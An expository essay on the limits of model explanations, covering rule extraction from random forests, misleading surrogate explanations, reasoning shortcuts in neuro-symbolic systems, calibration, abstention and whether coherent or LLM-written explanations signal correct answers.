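In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods for turning a random forest into something readable. They used 11 simulations and 67 real datasets, 39 for classification and 28 for regression. They measured how closely each method's predictions matched the forest's and, separately, how closely the variables it used matched the forest's. They report the results mainly as rankings.

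The two measures often favoured different methods. When the task was to predict a number, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 real datasets. But the method that best matched the forest's use of variables picks the most typical tree from the forest, and its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's. In a simulation where the label depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held, RuleFit's rules matched the forest's predictions best but used rather different variables. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

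inTrees had the best average rank for predicting labels on the real datasets. It takes rules from the forest's trees and arranges the best of them in a rule list, but it chooses each rule's label and measures its error using the true outcomes in the training data, not the forest's predictions. An error of 5% for an inTrees rule therefore measures something quite different from an anchor's precision of 0.95, which is how often the anchor matches the model's predictions for invented cases.

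In one of the simulations, 8 of 100 variables affected the outcome and the other 92 were noise. The typical tree used all 100. Node Harvest, which builds its own collection of rules to copy the forest, typically used 7 of the 8 real variables and no noise. Mairhöfer and colleagues count noise variables against an explanation, which makes sense for someone who wants to learn about the world. But the typical tree is part of the forest, so the forest did use those variables. An explanation that leaves them out looks more sensible than the model it describes, and someone checking the model for mistakes would want to see them.

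### Local rules that contradict each other

Many tools fit a simple rule to the model's behaviour near one case instead of describing the whole model. Such a rule can be accurate near that case but wrong further away, and the tool usually doesn't show the user where it stops being accurate.

Two extracted rules can each fit the applicant they were made for and still contradict each other. Suppose one applicant gets the rule "income under 25,000, so refuse" and a similar applicant gets "loan under 5,000, so lend". Someone with an income of 22,000 who wants to borrow 4,000 meets both rules, which give opposite labels. Rules in a readable rule set can also overlap and conflict, but there the model has a way to break the tie, whereas these two rules are separate descriptions of a model that uses neither. Two abductive explanations for the same model cannot conflict like this, because if they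 had different labels and one possible case met both, the model would have to give that case both labels.

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, built a score for contradictions between rules. Two rules contradict each other if they give different labels and overlap by at least a set amount (1% in the main tests) among the cases closest to the one explained. The score is higher when the rules overlap more and use the same features. To reduce the score, they find the single extra condition that best separates the conflicting labels among the cases both rules cover. They add it to the rule that is too broad, but only if that rule still covers the case it was meant to explain.

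Bobek and Mozolewski tried this on six standard datasets with the tool LUX, which produced one rule per case. The contradiction score fell by about 11% on average, from 0.0254 to 0.0230, so most of the measured contradiction remained. The rules' predictive performance, which they call "fidelity", hardly changed. But they calculated it against the true labels, so it does not show whether the edited rules still agreed with the model.

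The difference matters in their case study of a coal-cutting machine. A random forest used sensor data to identify what the machine was doing, and LUX produced rules to explain the forest's output. The researchers added expert-written rules that the program could not change, so when two rules conflicted, it could narrow only the LUX rule. The contradiction score fell by 69% and predictive performance rose by 15%. This is good for someone who wants accurate rules about the machine, but if the forest had learned something the experts would reject, a LUX rule that revealed it would be among the first the program edited.

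### Explanations that hide what the model uses

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* how far a high-fidelity explanation can mislead people when someone designs it to. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by US courts. They first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a model should and should not use to predict who would flee or commit a new crime. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

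The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features that the students wanted. Its accuracy on test data was about 83%. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so they could show it to some of the students and learn what people thought of it when they knew how it worked. For the others, they built three rule sets that copied the model's labels, controlling which features could appear in each. They randomly assigned each of 41 students to see one of the four rule sets, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

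| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First rule set | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second rule set | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third rule set | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model, so its accuracy and mistakes can't explain the differences in trust. Fidelity can't explain them either, because the first rule set had the highest fidelity of the three and earned the least trust. The students' written reasons were mostly about whether the explanations included race and gender, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 88% is very large.

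The remaining six students could explore the model through different explanations, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people can recognize a misleading explanation if they choose the questions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can be misleading. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value. For example, in a completely segregated town, everyone of one race might live in the north and everyone of the other in the south. If a model refuses loans based on race and a surrogate refuses them based on neighbourhood, the two agree about every resident. The surrogate's fidelity is therefore 100%, even though its rules don't include race.

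An abductive explanation would show that neighbourhood alone does not determine this model's label, because the solver considers every possible combination of features, including a person of the first race who lives in the south. An anchor program that varied race and neighbourhood separately would show the same thing. One that generated only realistic residents would never produce such a person, so it would give the neighbourhood rule a precision of 1. More realistic cases make an anchor's precision a better guide to how the model treats real applicants, but they also make it easier for a rule to cite an innocuous feature in place of the one the model uses.

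## Correct rules applied to misread inputs

The rules about loans and defendants use facts that somebody had already recorded, such as a person's income or age, but a photograph comes with no such facts. A neuro-symbolic model uses a neural network to turn the raw input into named concepts, then applies explicit rules to them to get a label. If the network misreads the input, a correct rule can produce a wrong label.

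### From pixels to a label

Researchers often test these systems on adding handwritten digits. The input is two images with one digit each, and the label is their sum. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, but the writer nearly closed the lower curve of the 5:

| Step | What the system has | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Two images | A 3 and a 5 |
| Concepts | 3 and 6 | 3 and 5 |
| Rule | Add the two digits | Add the two digits |
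| Label | 9 | 8 |

The system answers 9 "because 3 + 6 = 9". The explanation is coherent, and it is faithful to the last two steps because the system did add 3 and 6. Anyone who compares the explanation with the images can see that the system misread a 5 as a 6. They can then correct the digit and rerun the rule to get 8, without retraining anything.

Real systems are less tidy, because the network gives each digit a probability. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe several ways to combine these probabilities with rules. One common design calculates

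P(label) = the total probability of all the concept combinations that lead to that label

Suppose the network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being a 2, and the second a 60% chance of being a 6 and a 40% chance of being a 5. The sum 9 can only come from 3 + 6, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The sum 8 can come from 3 + 5 or 2 + 6, with a total probability of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The system therefore answers 8, which is correct. An explanation that listed only the most likely digits, 3 and 6, would not match this answer, because they sum to 9. Other designs pick the most likely digits first and then apply the rule, so they would answer 9.

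In a third design, the rules affect only the training. The trained network outputs the digits and the sum separately, without adding the digits. "Because 3 + 6 = 9" would therefore be a poor explanation of how the system got its answer, even if the digits happened to add up to the sum. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) say that one advantage of keeping the rules explicit is that people can still inspect the reasoning when the system makes a prediction.

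### How errors add up

A rule with several conditions depends on the network reading several concepts correctly. If the network gets each of four concepts right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. With ten concepts, the figure is 60%. Errors do less damage when they tend to occur on the same images. For four concepts, the share of images with every concept read correctly ranges from 95%, if the network misreads all four on the same images, down to 80%, if it never misreads more than one on the same image.

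The label can be right more often than the full set of concepts, because some misreadings don't affect it. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides whether the first is greater. It answers no, and the first digit of each number is enough to settle this, since a number that starts with 0 can't be greater than one of the same length that starts with 1. If the network reads each digit correctly 95% of the time, it gets all six right only 74% of the time, but the two decisive ones 90% of the time.

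Misreading a single digit always makes a sum wrong, although two errors can cancel out. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) lists four systems that used the correct addition rules and got between 97.2% and 98.0% of the sums right. Addition has no exceptions, so the remaining errors must come from misread digits. A network that reads 99% of single digits correctly would be expected to get about 98% of the sums right.

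### Tracing a mistake to its source

Barbiero and colleagues also built a system, the Deep Concept Reasoner, which generates a new rule for each case. For every concept, one small network determines whether the rule should require the concept or its absence, and another determines whether the concept is relevant. The rule for a banana might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" left out because bananas can be soft or hard. The system then applies the rule to the predicted concepts.

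Barbiero and colleagues examined five of the system's mistakes on two artificial datasets. In one dataset, the label should be 1 if exactly one of two concepts is true, and 0 otherwise. The system found both concepts false and correctly predicted 0, but the dataset wrongly gave the label as 1. The other four mistakes came from a dataset with three concepts, and they attribute them all to mispredicted concepts. In three of the four, the system read the concepts as false, true and true and predicted 1, when the true label was 0.

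The system builds its rules from the network's internal representations of the concepts, and Barbiero and colleagues report that in these four cases the mispredicted concepts also led to incorrect rules. The four are therefore not pure cases of a correct rule applied to a misread input. The trace alone also can't show whether a case was misread or mislabelled, because either way it contains some concepts, a rule that fits them, and a prediction that disagrees with the dataset. Telling them apart requires checking the original input or already knowing the true concepts.

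*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent example. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, identified the objects in pictures of simple objects, and an ordinary program answered questions about them. Asked for the material of a green cylinder that was the same size as a yellow metal cube, the system answered "rubber", but the cylinder was metal. The intermediate output showed that Gemini had identified the cylinder as rubber, so the mistake was in reading the picture, not in the program's reasoning about sizes and colours.

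The cylinder's material was hard to tell from the picture, and most people would also make some of the other "misreadings" in the same experiments. In a task with five handwritten digits, Gemini read the last one as a 1. The dataset labels it a 2, though Stein and colleagues think it looks more like a 1. A network trained specifically for the task read it as a 2 and got the sum right, but the researchers suspect the network had memorised the image. When they added 3% noise to images of handwritten arithmetic, the accuracy of the specially trained system fell by 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the system that used a general-purpose model.

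### Correcting the probabilities

The probability a network assigns to a concept can also be wrong. Suppose it gives a group of birds a 90% chance of having a striped wing, but only 60% of them have one. A rule that requires a striped wing will then apply to many birds that it shouldn't. Calibration corrects this by measuring how often the concept is present at each score in a set of labelled images, and replacing the score with that frequency. Isotonic calibration, the method used in the next experiment, never reverses the order of two scores, so it doesn't improve the network's ranking of which birds are more likely to have the stripe.

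Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, calibrated each concept separately in photographs of birds and other animals. A network estimated the probability of each named attribute, and readable models predicted the species from those probabilities. One of the models was FERL, their own rule learner, whose conditions can be partly true. The table gives accuracy before and after calibration:

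| Model | 20 bird classes | 200 bird classes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | 77.7% → 86.3% | 59.4% → 65.2% | 95.1% → 94.9% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 80.3% → 85.6% | 64.7% → 64.8% | 94.7% → 94.5% |
| Logistic regression | 88.4% → 88.5% | 70.4% → 70.7% | 95.8% → 95.8% |

On the 20 bird classes, calibration removed almost two fifths of FERL's errors. Someone who saw only the final accuracies might have blamed the rules and tried to learn better ones. But the benefit depends on the data and the model. Calibration did not help on the animals, where accuracy was already about 95%, and the ordinary tree gained almost nothing from it on the 200 bird classes.

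Logistic regression barely changed on any of the datasets. It uses many more concepts for each decision than FERL does, which may make it less sensitive to an error in any one of them. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez limited it to the same number of concepts as FERL, its accuracy on the 20 bird classes was only 74.2%, even after calibration.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

A misreading is harder to notice when the label is right, because nobody has an obvious reason to check the trace. Marconato and colleagues call it a "reasoning shortcut" when a neuro-symbolic model predicts labels accurately, and in line with its rules, by giving its concepts the wrong meanings.

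Their main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The training data consist of dashcam images and the correct action for each, without labels for the concepts. The network could learn to report a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. The car would then always stop when it should. But if it stopped for a pedestrian on a road with no traffic lights, it would give "red light" as the reason.

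The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. An ambulance may have a rule that allows it to drive through red lights in an emergency. If it uses the same network, it will also drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

The same thing can happen with digits. Suppose the training data contain only two examples: 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A network could read every 4 as a 3, 5 as a 6, 3 as a 1 and 2 as a 4. It would get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The reason given for the first answer would be "because 3 + 6 = 9", the same reason given for the wrong answer for 3 and 5.

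Reasoning shortcuts can arise when the concepts have no labels during training, the rules allow different concepts to lead to the same label, and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong meanings. A network may still learn the right meanings under these conditions, but good label accuracy is no evidence that it has.

More varied training data can help. If the digit network also has to learn that 5 + 5 = 10, it must read a 5 as a 5. It then has to read a 4 as a 4 to get 5 + 4 = 9. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 means it must also read the 3 correctly, and 3 + 2 = 5 then does the same for the 2.

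For some rules, no amount of labeled data can guarantee that a network reads its inputs correctly. Suppose a network reads two binary digits and a rule then labels them as equal or different. There are four possible pairs, and the network could read each as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 ways of reading them. The labels will all be correct as long as it reads equal pairs as equal and different pairs as different. That leaves two choices for each pair, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 ways produce perfect labels. One of these is the correct reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts that misread at least one pair. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. More examples can't rule this out, because it labels them all correctly.

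Another approach is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product of the digits as well as the sum, and state that only the correct reading then fits the two original examples. But a network that swapped 4 and 5 would still get the sum 9 and the product 20. Asking which digit is larger would rule out the swap.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but this takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to label every possible combination. Developers can also change the rules, or require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which stops it from reading two different digits as the same one. None of these remedies works in every case. Marconato and colleagues list four methods, including concept labels, that researchers have tried on a driving dataset, and none prevented every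 shortcut.

If developers can't remove the shortcuts, they may still be able to identify which concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to predict the correct labels while differing as much as possible in how they identify concepts. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights, and another might classify red lights as pedestrians. If all the networks agree on green lights, the system can assign high confidence to green lights and low confidence to the other two concepts. This doesn't correct the explanation, but it gives the reader a reason not to rely on it.

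Stein and colleagues looked for wrong concepts behind right answers in real systems. They took the problems that a specially trained system got right and a system using Gemini got wrong, and checked whether the trained system had identified the concepts correctly. It had in only 14% of these cases for the pictures of objects, and in 16% for a task of identifying plants from their leaves. These percentages don't apply to all of the trained system's right answers, because the sample included only problems that the Gemini system got wrong.

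People who judged the leaf concepts rejected the trained system's description of the leaf's edge in 59% of cases and of its shape in 60%, even though the system had named the plant correctly each time. On texture, people agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict, so their judgments could not show whether the system was right. The rules came from a forestry database and used features that are often impossible to see in a photograph, but the network had to output those features anyway to name the plant correctly.

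### Valid proofs from a wrong translation

When the input is text, a language model can translate it into logic for a solver, as in SatLM. The solver reasons exactly, but only about the formulas it receives.

Suppose a policy says that nobody may enter the laboratory without a badge. A language model might translate this as "if someone has a badge, they may enter". Dana has a badge, so the solver proves that Dana may enter. The proof is valid, but the policy doesn't say that a badge is sufficient. Dana might also need safety training, for example. A reader who understands the formula can find the mistake by comparing it with the original sentence. Omissions are harder to notice. If the policy also says that visitors need an escort and the model leaves this out, the conclusion may be wrong even if every line of the proof correctly translates some part of the policy.

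Stein and colleagues tested models on a similar task using short texts about families. A neural model extracts facts such as who is whose son, and a program combines them to work out how two people are related. In one case, Gemini extracted the right facts, but the program's rules were too limited to deduce an answer. The specially trained model supplied the false fact that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, and the program derived the correct answer from it. The trained system's facts were correct in 0% of the problems that it got right and the Gemini system got wrong.

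Systems that used general-purpose models did much better overall. On the family texts, the best of them was 39 percentage points more accurate than the best specially trained system. When Gemini only extracted the facts and left the reasoning to the program, accuracy stayed high as the problems got longer. Gemini was less accurate when it did all the reasoning in words. Translating text into facts can therefore be worthwhile, even though it adds a step where mistakes can occur.

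The risk is greater when the language model also writes the rules. Stein and colleagues show an example in which ChatGPT wrote and ran incorrect code to answer a question about a picture of objects. A record of such a run would show the computer following its instructions exactly, but the instructions would be for a different question. Marra and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the formal description captures it and the system gives the symbols their intended meanings.

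### How the network read the image

In the digit example, the trace leads back to the 6 but doesn't show why the network misread a 5 as a 6. Marra and colleagues likewise say that the trace is faithful to the reasoning with symbols but does not explain how the network produced the symbols.

Paul and colleagues offer a partial answer. They first find an abductive explanation for the label, which here is a minimal set of readings. For the binary numbers 000 and 101, the set contains the readings of the two first digits. They then find an abductive explanation, in terms of pixels, for the network's reading of each of those two digit images. They can ignore the other four images.

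The first step can narrow the search a lot. In one test, a system had to find the length of the shortest path through a grid of 25 cells while avoiding ghosts. On average, the contents of about 18% of the cells, or four or five, were enough to determine the answer. The second step is slower. An explanation guaranteed to hold for every possible image took about eight minutes on average, even though the network that read the cells was small. The method could not finish in a reasonable time on purely neural systems of similar accuracy because their networks were too large.

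For the misread 5, the method would produce a set of pixels and a proof that the network reads a 6 whenever those pixels have their current values. This would show which parts of the image are enough to cause the mistake, but not why the network associates them with a 6. As with the book example, the explanation depends on the order in which the program tries to remove pixels. If it starts at the top left and works down, most of the pixels in the explanation will be near the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore had it try to remove dark pixels and those near the edges first. The remaining pixels then tend to lie on the bright strokes of the digit, which makes the explanations look more sensible, but this is partly a result of the order the researchers chose.

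## How much an explanation says about whether the label is right

A coherent explanation is evidence that a label is right only if it accompanies right labels more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how strong the evidence is:

P(right, given a coherent explanation) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Here *p* is the model's accuracy, *a* is the share of its right labels that come with a coherent explanation, and *b* is the same share for its wrong labels. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so that 800 of its 1,000 predictions are right and 200 are wrong. Three different explanation programs might give these results:

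| Right labels with a coherent explanation | Wrong labels with one | Chance the label is right if the explanation is coherent | Chance if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (800) | 100% (200) | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | Never happens |
| 95% (760) | 90% (180) | 760 / 940 = 0.81 | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |
| 90% (720) | 30% (60) | 720 / 780 = 0.92 | 80 / 220 = 0.36 |

If a program gives a coherent explanation for 95% of right labels and 90% of wrong ones, a coherent explanation raises the chance that the label is right by only about one percentage point.

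Most of the methods described so far belong in the top row. A rule list always applies one of its rules or the default, a decision tree always has exactly one matching path, and the deletion algorithm for abductive explanations always returns a set of values that is enough to determine the label. A reader who thought the label had an 80% chance of being right before seeing the explanation should therefore still think so afterwards.

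### What the program has to work with

A more sophisticated program would still have to compute its explanation from the model and the input, without the true label. If two loan applicants have identical files, the model gives them the same label and the program has no basis for explaining those labels differently, even if one applicant later defaults and the other repays.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general version of this point. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome goes with each combination of features and predictions, and who always chooses the action with the best expected result. If *R* is the average result this person achieves, then:

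*R*(features, prediction, explanation) = *R*(features, prediction)

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that anything computed from a piece of information is at most as useful as the information itself. By the same reasoning, the prediction also adds nothing if the ideal decision-maker already has every feature the model uses.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about readers who know nothing about the subject. Their example is an alien who sorts articles by topic but doesn't understand human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether the article is about sport.

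Explanations may still be useful in practice despite these proofs, because real loan officers don't know all the frequencies, and a short rule may draw attention to something important in a long file. Someone who sees the rule without the file also learns a few facts about the applicant. Guo and colleagues estimated how much information explanations carry by themselves, using data from an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The ideal decision-maker would get 40% to 50% of the benefit of reading the full review from just the highlighted words or a pair of similar reviews. In a medical task with chest X-rays, the explanations carried much less of the available information.

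### The record of each rule

The fact that some rule fired is no evidence that the label is right, but the identity of the rule can be. Suppose the lender tests its three-line list on another 2,000 past borrowers, whose records it held out when building the list:

| Line of the list | Borrowers it decides | Right labels | Precision for the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two missed payments and an income under 20,000: refuse | 100 | 84 | 0.84 |
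| Loan more than three times income: refuse | 200 | 124 | 0.62 |
| Everyone else: lend | 1,700 | 1,392 | 0.82 |
| Whole list | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0.80 |

The reasons in all three lines are equally coherent. But the rule about large loans produces about 8% of the right labels and 19% of the wrong ones, so when it fires, the chance that the label is right falls from 0.80 to 0.62. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the lender calculated these figures from the true outcomes of the held-out borrowers. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations. For example, a tool for detecting fake hotel reviews could report that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

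People are unlikely to guess such figures correctly from a few explanations. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows how far off a reader can be, using a model that classifies film reviews. In one review, an explanation tool gave the word "memorable" an importance of 0.48 for a positive label. A reader might conclude that even more positive words, such as "flawless", would score at least as high, but only 3.1% of them did. For the conclusion to hold 90% of the time, the reader would have to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be of much use. The example is about how the model behaves, not whether it is right, but a reader who guesses a rule's precision from one case is also drawing a conclusion from too little evidence.

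### Readers who know the subject

A reader can also use knowledge that the model lacks. According to Chen and colleagues, readers can judge whether a feature is relevant and whether it affects the label in a sensible way. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule made the second kind of judgment, since asthma is relevant to pneumonia but should raise the risk.

Suppose doctors accept the rule behind 90% of a model's right labels and 30% of its wrong ones. A label whose rule they accept then has a 0.92 chance of being right, up from 0.80, as in the bottom row of the first table. The explanation helps by giving the doctors something to judge, but the evidence comes from their judgment. If they accepted every rule that sounded medical, the chance would stay at 0.80.

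Expert objections can also be mistaken. In the dataset that Chen and colleagues discuss, the word "Chicago" helps predict whether a hotel review is fake, although most people would call it irrelevant. Paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who rejected every explanation that relied on "Chicago" would therefore reject many correct labels.

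Knowing the subject helps less when the error is an ordinary exception to a good rule. An expert on crime can judge whether young men are more likely than others to face a new charge, but can't work out from "male and aged 18 to 20" which young men will.

### Explanations that a reader can check

Some explanations expose a mistake in the individual case. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, the car misread a 20 km/h sign. If it reports a limit of 50, a passenger who can see the sign would know that something is wrong.

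Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their example is a program that reports whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check the answer. If the program highlights a route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses a wall is less informative, because the maze may have another route that doesn't.

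The loan rule allows much less checking. A loan officer can check the missed payments and the income for errors, but can't use the rule to check whether this applicant will default. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting reoffending, where explanations usually list the features that most influenced the model's prediction.

Guo and colleagues disagree that explanations have to make answers verifiable. A general warning that a model is unreliable doesn't verify any particular answer, but it could still improve decisions by encouraging people to use what they know. A doctor who can see the patient, for example, may have information the model never received.

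### Measuring whether good explanations go with right answers

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested whether the quality of an explanation predicts a correct answer. InstructGPT, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote a short explanation with each answer. An explanation was "consistent" if it supported the answer (a property close to coherence) and "factual" if it matched the text the model was given.

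One task used made-up facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asked who hangs out with a student. Another required the model to combine information from two paragraphs and ignore two misleading ones. Each task had 250 questions, and the percentages that Ye and Durrett report imply the following counts:

| Task and quality of the explanation | Right answers that have it | Wrong answers that have it | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the explanation has it |
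|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts, consistent | 134 of 137 | 104 of 113 | 55% | 56% |
| Made-up facts, factual | 120 of 137 | 9 of 113 | 55% | 93% |
| Paragraphs, consistent | 152 of 155 | 76 of 95 | 62% | 67% |
| Paragraphs, factual | 152 of 155 | 47 of 95 | 62% | 76% |

On the made-up facts, 98% of right answers and 92% of wrong ones had consistent explanations, so consistency was of almost no use as a sign of correctness. The same was true of a third task, in which the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Its explanations were consistent 98.8% of the time, but only 62% of its answers were right, so at least 92 of its 95 wrong answers came with an explanation that supported them.

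Factuality was a much better sign of a right answer on the made-up facts, because if both facts are in the text and together support the answer, the answer must be right. Ye and Durrett used this to raise the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%, by going through its top five answers until they found one with a factual explanation. On the paragraph questions, a factual explanation was only moderate evidence of a right answer, but an explanation that did not match the text was strong evidence of a wrong one. Only 3 of the 51 answers with such explanations were right.

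Factuality did not always match correctness more often than consistency did. In the table, the model answered the made-up questions before explaining its answers. When it explained first, factuality matched correctness 66.5% of the time and consistency matched it 68.8% of the time, so neither was a very good guide.

Results for more recent models are mixed. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. When separate tools produced or helped to produce the explanations, the explanations were about equally faithful for right and wrong decisions. A faithful explanation is therefore no sign that the decision is right. The paper counts the result as an advantage, which it is for a developer who needs accurate explanations of mistakes.

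Claude-4.6's own explanations were much more faithful when its decision was right than when it was wrong, with a gap of about 0.47 in the faithfulness score. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut the gap to 0.09, and ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1 showed almost no gap. Ordinary users would find it hard to use even a large gap to judge whether a label is right, because measuring faithfulness requires testing the model, not just reading the explanation.

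In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images. One of the 14, GPT-5.4 mini, had written the answers and a plausible explanation for each, whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding a plain explanation reduced the judges' average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones.

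With explanations, the judges were more willing to accept any answer, but their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. If 80% of the answers were right, an answer accepted at these average rates would have an 84% chance of being right without explanations and an 83% chance with them. At least one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was an exception and rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones when it saw the explanations. Explanations can mislead people too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at detecting wrong predictions.

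### Attaching a reliable figure to a rule

The simplest way to make a rule informative is to print its precision on held-out cases next to it, along with the number of cases. A rule that was right for 19 of 20 people and one that was right for 950 of 1,000 both have a precision of 0.95, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.99 for the first and from 0.93 to 0.96 for the second. The cases need to be held out because a learning program chooses rules that do well on its training data, so their precision there is usually higher than on new cases.

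Each leaf of a decision tree can include an estimate of how likely its label is to be right. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd, 2023) does this for a dataset of 10,000 machine records, 339 of which were failures. An ordinary tree bases its probabilities on the training records in each leaf, and these probabilities tend to be too extreme. For example, if 9 out of 10 records in a leaf were failures, the tree gives any new machine that reaches that leaf a 90% chance of failing.

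The Venn-Abers method corrects them with a separate set of labelled cases. It adds the new machine to this set twice, first as if it had not failed and then as if it had, and calculates a calibrated probability each time. The two results, *p*₀ and *p*₁, form an interval. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning them into a single figure:

*p* = *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁)

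Suppose 3 of the separate cases reach a leaf and 2 of them are failures. Counting the new machine as working gives 2 failures out of 4, or 0.50, and counting it as a failure gives 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The single figure is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60. If 200 of 300 cases were failures, the interval would be only 0.664 to 0.668. The width therefore shows how much data lies behind the estimate. (The full method fits a rising step function across all the leaves, so it sometimes pools neighbouring leaves.)

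In the machine data, this made little difference to accuracy but greatly improved the probabilities. Johansson and colleagues grouped the predictions by their stated probability and compared that probability with the share of each group that actually failed. For predicted failures, the average gap fell from 0.086 to 0.016, but the tree detected fewer of the failures, 59.5% instead of 64.5%.

The method mathematically guarantees that one of the two probabilities is calibrated, but *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) assumes that all the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. A calibrated probability for the asthma rule would therefore be unreliable for patients whom a doctor sent home because of it.

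### Declining to give a single label

Some models can abstain when the evidence for a label is weak. FERL, the rule learner from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, builds abstention into its rules. It grows a decision tree with soft thresholds. To set each threshold, the deep version finds the best cut-off in each of many random resamples of the data, takes the median of these cut-offs, and uses their spread to set the width of the soft zone.

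Take an invented tree with one threshold, at an income of 20,000, and a soft zone that extends 2,000 on either side. In the low-income leaf, 90% of past borrowers defaulted, and in the other leaf 30% did. For an applicant who earns 19,000, the program works as follows:

1. **Firing strength.** The applicant is three quarters of the way from the top of the soft zone to the bottom, so the low-income leaf fires with a strength of 0.75 and the other leaf with 0.25. With a longer path, the program would multiply the strengths of all its conditions.
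2. **Evidence from each leaf.** The low-income leaf puts 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 on "default" and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 on "repay". The remaining 0.25 goes to ignorance, which supports neither label. The other leaf puts 0.075 on "default", 0.175 on "repay" and 0.75 on ignorance.
3. **Combination.** The program multiplies each amount from one leaf by each amount from the other. It discards the products that combine "default" with "repay" and rescales the rest to add up to 1. This leaves 0.657 on "default", 0.129 on "repay" and 0.214 on ignorance.
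4. **Prediction set.** The program keeps every label whose amount is no more than the ignorance below the highest one. The cut-off is 0.657 − 0.214 = 0.443, so only "default" remains.

For an applicant who earns exactly 20,000, both leaves fire at 0.5, which puts 0.440 on "default", 0.260 on "repay" and 0.299 on ignorance. The cut-off falls to 0.141, so the program keeps both labels. This counts as abstaining, because there are no other possible labels.

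FERL also abstains on cases far outside the range of its training data. Its rules fire more weakly the further a feature moves beyond the values seen in training, until nearly everything is assigned to ignorance. An ordinary tree would send such a case to a leaf and report the usual confidence.

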